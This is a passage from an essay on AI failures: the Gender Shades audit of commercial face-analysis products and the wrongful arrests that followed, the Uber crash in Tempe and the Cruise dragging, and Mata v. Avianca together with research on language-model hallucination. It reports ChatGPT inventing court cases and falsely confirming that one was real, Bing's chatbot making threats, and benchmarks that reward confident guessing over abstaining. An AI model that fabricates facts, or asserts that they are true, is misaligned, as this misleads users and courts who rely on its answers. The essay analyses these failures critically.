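| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's product labeled more than a third of darker-skinned women as men, when random guessing would have mislabeled half. None of the three products got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so neither skin type nor sex alone explained its errors. This shows why the researchers looked at the two together.

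The African portraits were generally lower in quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution photos of people with a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, and the only people Microsoft's product misclassified in the South African photos were darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

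The portraits were well lit and the people in them faced the camera, so error rates on ordinary snapshots would probably have been higher. The study tested how well software sorted faces into male and female, which is a different task from recognising a particular person. It therefore could not show how often police software picks the wrong suspect, although people have often cited it as if it did.

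Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, two months before publication, much as security researchers privately warn companies about software flaws. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

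This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism worked. The three companies may have been improving their products anyway, and nobody had given Amazon's or Kairos's products the same test in 2017, so those two companies' progress is unknown. The three companies had not trained their products on the test images, because the researchers had not yet released them. The improvements also show that this disparity, unlike the one in COMPAS, was largely a bug. Each photo has a correct label in the researchers' scheme, so a better program can label more photos correctly for every group at once.

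### A failure that no single user can see

Alciné knew that Google Photos had failed as soon as he opened it. A Broward County defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 could not be sure the software had failed. Even a defendant who was certain of never reoffending could not tell whether COMPAS made this mistake more often about Black people, because that requires comparing thousands of cases. A darker-skinned woman whom IBM's software labeled male would have seen the error, but she would not have known that it was over a hundred times as common for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men.

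The companies were also unlikely to point out the pattern. None of the three in *Gender Shades* published its product's accuracy on the existing tests, and even the least accurate product was right about 88% of the time, so an overall figure would have been reassuring anyway.

Finding this kind of failure takes an audit that compares many of a system's outputs across groups. Neither ProPublica nor Buolamwini and Gebru needed to see the code. ProPublica needed a county with strong open-records laws, and *Gender Shades* needed products that anyone could try and a set of labeled faces. Where outsiders can get neither the records nor access to the product, the same failure can continue without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

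The audits also changed who could call a system a failure. COMPAS worked roughly as advertised, and Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied that anything had gone wrong. ProPublica called it a failure on the grounds that it caused harm, and blamed both the formula and the company.

### The research that took it up

The study of algorithmic fairness predates both scandals. A series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014, before Google released Photos. ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who looked at 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that a risk score other than COMPAS wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. These numbers are similar to ProPublica's, but they caused no comparable uproar.

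ProPublica gave researchers already in the field a public dataset and a problem that people outside it cared about. Kleinberg's group and Chouldechova both worked with the Broward data. In October 2016 Srebro, Moritz Hardt and Eric Price proposed a definition of non-discrimination that requires equal error rates across groups. Researchers call such definitions fairness metrics, and they now had several to choose from. Statistical parity, for example, requires a program to select the same share of each group, and is similar to the four-fifths rule for hiring. Chouldechova thought statistical parity made sense for employment but was hard to justify for predicting crime.

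*Gender Shades* also encouraged a different line of work on documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to disclose who appears in their training and test data, and to report accuracy for each group. Gebru and others soon turned these requests into standard documents. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and whom it includes, while a model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. A buyer can use these documents to ask about a disparity before it hurts anyone, but only if the developer has measured it and published the result.

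The workshops grew into the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 and published Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* in its proceedings. The conference later joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and became known as FAccT. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field of AI ethics to *Gender Shades* and other studies of discrimination by systems already in use.

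Auditing spread faster than agreement on how to do it. In its summary of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a FAccT 2022 paper, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded, describes audits as increasingly popular but poorly defined. The lack of a clear definition matters because a company can hire its own auditor and choose the test. The COMPAS case had shown that a vendor could pass a valid test of predictive parity and fail an equally valid test of error rates. AJL researchers also looked at whether companies could pay outsiders to report discriminatory behaviour, as many already pay hackers to report security flaws.

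### From error rates to a wrongful arrest

Buolamwini and Gebru warned in 2018 that police might accuse someone of a crime because software confidently misidentified a face in security footage. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

In one Kentucky case, police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio alleges in his complaint that department policy allowed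 officers to use a match only as a lead, not as proof of identity.

More accurate software would make such arrests rarer but would not end them. Suppose a program wrongly matches two faces once in 100,000 comparisons. A police search of a database of a million people would then return about ten innocent lookalikes, and one of them may resemble the suspect more closely than anyone else does. If the program makes more false matches for one group, more of the lookalikes will come from that group.

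Osorio's lawsuit, however, is about the detective's failure to check the match. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss it, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also ruled that, at this stage of the case, Kilmer did not have qualified immunity, which can shield officials from such suits. Under that reasoning, the arrest would be just as unlawful if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

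## The Uber crash in Tempe: failure as a fatal accident, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

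Northpointe could deny that COMPAS had failed, but the Tempe crash was undeniably a failure, so people argued about its cause. They had unusually good evidence because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs and camera footage. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did to within a tenth of a second.

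### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where it would go, and steered or slowed the car to avoid it. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

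Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. If a woman is 10 feet from the kerb and half a second later is 12 feet from it, the two positions show that she is walking into the road. But if the software reclassifies her in between, it keeps only the second position, which alone doesn't show that she is moving. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk, and Herzberg crossed where there was none. It could still have predicted her path by tracking her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

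| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
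| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car therefore continued at about 44 mph as Herzberg walked toward its lane. Its software generated a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that steering around her was no longer possible.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, it was too late, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

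Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have helped little, even though it sounds like the worst of these decisions. The software had already lost more than four seconds when the delay began, and the logged speeds imply that the car was then roughly 70 feet from Herzberg. Uber also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within those limits would still have left the car travelling at about 35 mph when it hit her.

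Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber had disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, re-enacted the crash on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

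The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Judging from the logs, the software worked as Uber had designed it to.

### The driver and the company

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

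The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The investigators traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

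The investigators found that the Uber unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It used motorised dummies to train drivers to expect jaywalkers, but did not design the software to expect them, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber had a camera pointed at every driver, and caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones in the 11 months to February 2018. But supervisors seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

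Accident researchers sometimes compare safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. In Tempe the measures included the software's predictions, its emergency braking, Volvo's braking, the second employee, the supervisors and state oversight, though the state required no application to test a car with a driver inside. Uber itself had removed two of these measures. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, thought "accident" was the wrong word for a crash that was "predictable and avoidable".

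### A different kind of explanation

Zunger had explained the Google Photos label in a few tweets, and outsiders had to take the explanation on trust. The NTSB could check Uber's account against the logs, and it checked Vasquez's in the same way. Uber and Volvo were formal parties to its investigation. The NTSB's report is meant to prevent future accidents, so it does not assign legal fault, and US law bars its use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. McGregor later presented this approach, used in aviation, as a model for AI in general, and people called for similar access after the Hugging Face break-in in 2026.

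One limit of the model is that the Board can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Another limit is that the Board has to choose a probable cause, and its choice in this case was controversial.

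### Who paid for it

Blame quickly fell on Vasquez. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so Yavapai County reviewed the case instead. In a letter, its county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). The office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The decision came eight months before the NTSB finished its report.

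Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reported.

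Two years before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named this pattern the "moral crumple zone." The first version of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control.

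In the final version, Elish (2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly as many alarms sounded. News reports focused more on the pilots' errors than on the cockpit design, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing with the controls, or on the airline industry's reliance on automation, which left pilots out of practice. Automation often handles the easy parts of a job and leaves a person to take over in an emergency, which people do badly.

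Elish does not think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the public heard. Moral crumple zones are more likely when a dramatic accident becomes news before anyone has investigated it. Tempe fits this pattern, because within days of the crash television stations had repeatedly shown footage of Vasquez looking down.

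### Did she deserve the blame?

Vasquez did neglect her main duty, which was to watch the road. The Air France pilots, by contrast, tried to save their plane and failed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and Uber's policy banned phones. She faced a last-moment emergency only after she had missed several seconds in which an ordinary driver could have stopped.

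Her defenders can reply that the job itself was unreasonable. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, an expert on human factors in accidents, argues that the Board contradicted itself. He says the Board correctly explained that a driver inevitably loses vigilance after dozens of uneventful trips around the same route, and then "inexplicably" named the driver as the probable cause. Green also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind.

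This is a good argument about why attention drifts, but it only partly excuses Vasquez. Her streaming account was already active when the car left for the public road, so she had not slowly lost concentration during that trip. Perhaps dozens of earlier trips had taught her that watching the road was unnecessary, but starting a television show is still more of a choice than daydreaming.

The 18 other drivers are better evidence against Uber. If a company that hardly checked caught that many breaking the phone rule, it had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would not be watching. Uber still relied on a single driver as its main protection in an emergency. Vasquez and Uber can both be guilty, and the NTSB's list of causes includes both, but the criminal courts dealt only with her guilt. Elish's concept fits the case in that respect, but it also describes someone who had little control,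 which fits Vasquez less well.

### The engineers who took it up

Uber changed its software after the crash. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer waited a second before braking. Uber also brought back the second employee and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

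Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk are an example of scenario testing, in which engineers run a system through many versions of a dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur on a road. The method depends on someone thinking of the right scenario, and Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for jaywalking.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for Uber's tests would have had to claim that drivers would catch what the software missed. The obvious evidence would have been how often drivers looked at the road, which Uber's cameras could have shown. In 2020, the product-testing organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard developed with the company Edge Case Research. It sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover, including risk analysis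 and checks on the software. But it mainly concerns finished vehicles that need no human supervision, so it would have given Uber little guidance on supervising a test driver.

California used a simpler measure, requiring companies to report how often their software disengaged or a driver took over. Koopman and Osyk, whom the NTSB cites, pointed out that a company could improve its figures by making the software stay in control longer in risky situations. This resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, because the company would score well on a safety measure by making its cars less safe.

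Few of the people who called their work AI safety took part in this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes AI safety as a field that studies long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. The paper tries to connect the field with older research on industrial accidents, such as the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems with tightly linked parts will inevitably have accidents. The need to make this connection in 2021 suggests that the two fields were far apart.

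The separation was understandable. Road and aviation engineers already had investigators, standards bodies and decades of research on people who supervise machines. The NTSB had found overreliance on automation in two earlier car crashes. Uber's car also killed someone by failing to recognise a pedestrian, and a more capable car would have been safer, so it wasn't the kind of system AI safety researchers worried about most. Still, the fields shared some problems. Williams and Yampolskiy's list of AI safety topics includes robustness to unfamiliar conditions and human oversight of systems that are hard to supervise, and Uber had trouble with both.

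### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

By 2023 Cruise was running cars in San Francisco with nobody inside. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise publicly emphasised that the human driver had caused the first collision. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and it said the company had at first shown it only video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and lawyers it hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but hadn't pointed out what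 it showed. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise had no safety driver to blame, and this time prosecutors did pursue the company, but over what it had told the government rather than how its car had behaved. Concealment had become part of the failure, because a regulator who doesn't know that the car dragged a pedestrian can't ask whether the software will do it again.

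The false report mattered legally because a June 2021 NHTSA order required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems. A looser version of the order took effect in June 2025 and was still in force at the start of 2026. It gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it no longer covers crashes that cause only property damage below $1,000. In these reports, companies notify NHTSA of a crash and describe it. The reports do not contain anything like the second-by-second record that the NTSB assembled in Tempe, and NHTSA has to open its own investigation to get one.

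## Mata v. Avianca: failure as confident invention, 2023

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers responded with a brief citing court decisions in his favour, six of which did not exist. ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released a few months earlier, had made them up.

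### How six imaginary cases reached a judge

Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed the events in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, wrote the brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz could not practise in that court.

Schwartz needed federal cases, and his firm's research service gave him little access to them. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing the airline. It did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them.

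The fake decisions looked real at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number and named three real federal judges. But it began as a lawsuit over one man's death and became another man's lawsuit over being kept off an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another fake decision cited itself as precedent.

LoDuca checked the brief for style but read none of the cases. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Mata's lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he did not tell the court. Mata's lawyers admitted on 25 May that the excerpts came from ChatGPT, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

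Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. Schwartz's first affidavit implied that the chatbot had misled him before he submitted the cases. Twelve days later, he said he had asked only after the judge's threat in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. He said the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT wrote "without regard for the truth". Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

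On either account, asking ChatGPT could not have established whether the case was real. ChatGPT generated its reassurance the same way it had generated the case, so the reassurance was not independent evidence that the case existed. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can look up a real decision by its citation.

### Whom the judge blamed

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that fake opinions waste the time of opponents and courts, may deprive clients of arguments based on real cases, and encourage cynicism about the law.

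Castel faulted the lawyers, not the tool. He wrote that lawyers may use reliable AI, but that court rules give them a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate. Because he had raised the matter himself, he could impose this penalty only for bad faith, not for poor research alone. He found bad faith in the lawyers' false statements and their avoidance of facts they had strong reason to suspect. If they had told the truth in March or April, he wrote, the record "now would look quite different".

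OpenAI was not a party to the case, so the order does not clear it. Castel applied a rule that covers people who file papers in court, which a chatbot's maker could not have broken. As in Tempe, the nearest humans took the blame. But Schwartz had weeks to act, and his opponent had told him that the cases could not be found, so Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits him even less well than it fits Vasquez.

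### More than 2,000 cases

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. He was writing about a database that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

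Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and it omits fakes that no court discussed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American cases in the database as of October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

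The number of cases worldwide per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But part of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the whole fourth-quarter count, so some of the additions must be older decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising.

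The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations from real cases. After the error was discovered, he deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. People can also come across invented cases without opening a chatbot. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor in England cited one in 2026, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer to a web search.

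Courts still reason much as Castel did. In February 2026 a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

The same failure has occurred in government. On 10 April 2026 South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026), whose headline quotes his later explanation, reports that the new draft has been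 delayed until March 2027. Like Castel, Malatsi treated the invention as a failure by the people who should have checked it.

### From useful detail to false statement

Castel called the cases "fake" and "bogus" rather than "hallucinations", which soon became the usual word. Around 2000, "hallucination" had been a favourable term in image processing. *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, described software designed to enlarge a blurry picture of a face and, based on what it had learned from other faces, invent detail that the camera had not recorded.

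By 2018 researchers in machine translation were using "hallucination" for a fault in which a system wrote a fluent sentence that had little to do with the original. Researchers in automatic summarization used it for content that the source document did not support. ChatGPT then brought the term to the public, and "hallucinate" became Cambridge Dictionary's word of the year for 2023, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes. In both this use and the earlier one, for enlarging images of faces, a program fills a gap with something typical. This is a problem for legal citations because a court case has to exist, while an enlarged face only has to look right.

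Many people dislike the word "hallucination" because it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model answering a legal question perceives nothing. Sherwood (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, passed on the objection that the word suggests "a mind in the matrices". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed "confabulation", the medical term for filling gaps in a damaged memory with invented events, without meaning to deceive. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater preferred "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it. Schwartz's phrase "without regard for the truth" expresses much the same idea as Frankfurt's definition.

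The choice of word affects who gets the blame. "Hallucination" makes the invention sound like an illness of the machine, which is nobody's fault. "Confabulation" also implies no fault, but it draws attention to missing knowledge that engineers might supply. To call the output "bullshit" is to accuse someone of not caring about the truth. That is an odd accusation to make against a program, so the blame falls more naturally on the company that built and sold it. Castel's "fake" puts the blame on whoever files the document. None of these words suits the threats and declarations of love that Bing's chatbot produced in 2023, because those were not claims that anyone could check against a source.

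### Why pretraining leads to invention

The best-known explanation of why models invent things is that they guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces false statements even if everything in the text is true. They do so by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be turned into a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can label as valid whatever scores above a cutoff. They imagine testing this sorter on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and show that:

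error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if statements above the cutoff make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it toward zero.

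So a model that cannot sort something will also get it wrong when it writes. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. A sorter that can only guess is wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of nearly 100%, which fits the 364-in-365 chance that a randomly guessed birthday is wrong.

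To estimate how many facts are in this position, Kalai and colleagues adapt Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose an angler catches 100 fish, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next fish will be of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will get Einstein's right because that birthday appears many times.

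This fits the *Mata* case well. Legal citations, like spelling, follow rules that a model can learn from examples. But those rules don't reveal whether an obscure appeal exists, which is an arbitrary fact like a stranger's birthday. A model can therefore write correctly formatted citations without knowing which cases are real.

Even so, a finished product does not have to invent answers. A program that answered questions from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to all others would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

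### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests work against this. Nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess might earn a point on such a test, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

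Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should answer "I don't know."

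| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

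They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared only about the usual score would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

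### Objections to the account

One objection to the theory, which grew out of Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerns how it treats truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper counts as a fact anything that the source of the training text might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version allows for a separate set of errors but assumes that the training text contains none, which is false of the internet. The 2025 paper argues that errors in the text would only add to the model's errors. This seems right, because the paper estimates a minimum error rate.

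The scoring is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues admit. It treats a wrong birthday like a wrong weight limit for a lift, and a biography with one mistake like a biography with twenty. They also cite theoretical work that shows a drawback of abstaining. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

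The claim that tests cause the problem is less well supported than the mathematics. The Nature experiment gave existing models new instructions but did not train a model under the new scoring, so it can't show that better tests would produce more honest models. Companies may also prefer models that guess, since customers may like a chatbot that always has an answer. The scoring argument still explains why an honest model gets lower scores, and changing the tests would be easy to try.

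### How often models invent in 2026

There is no single hallucination rate, because researchers count different things. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review of 21 sources, did not combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, got 57% of the questions right on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, according to the website Live in the Future, so it answered more than a third of all the questions wrong. The test is deliberately hard, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use, but it fits the theory that developers have rewarded models more for knowing answers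 than for abstaining when unsure.

Products that cite sources have a different kind of error. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) reports an audit of 1,826 citations that the AI search engine Perplexity gave for factual claims about technology companies. In 34.7% of them, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. A reader can't check a claim through a dead link, whether or not the source was invented.

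### The research that took it up

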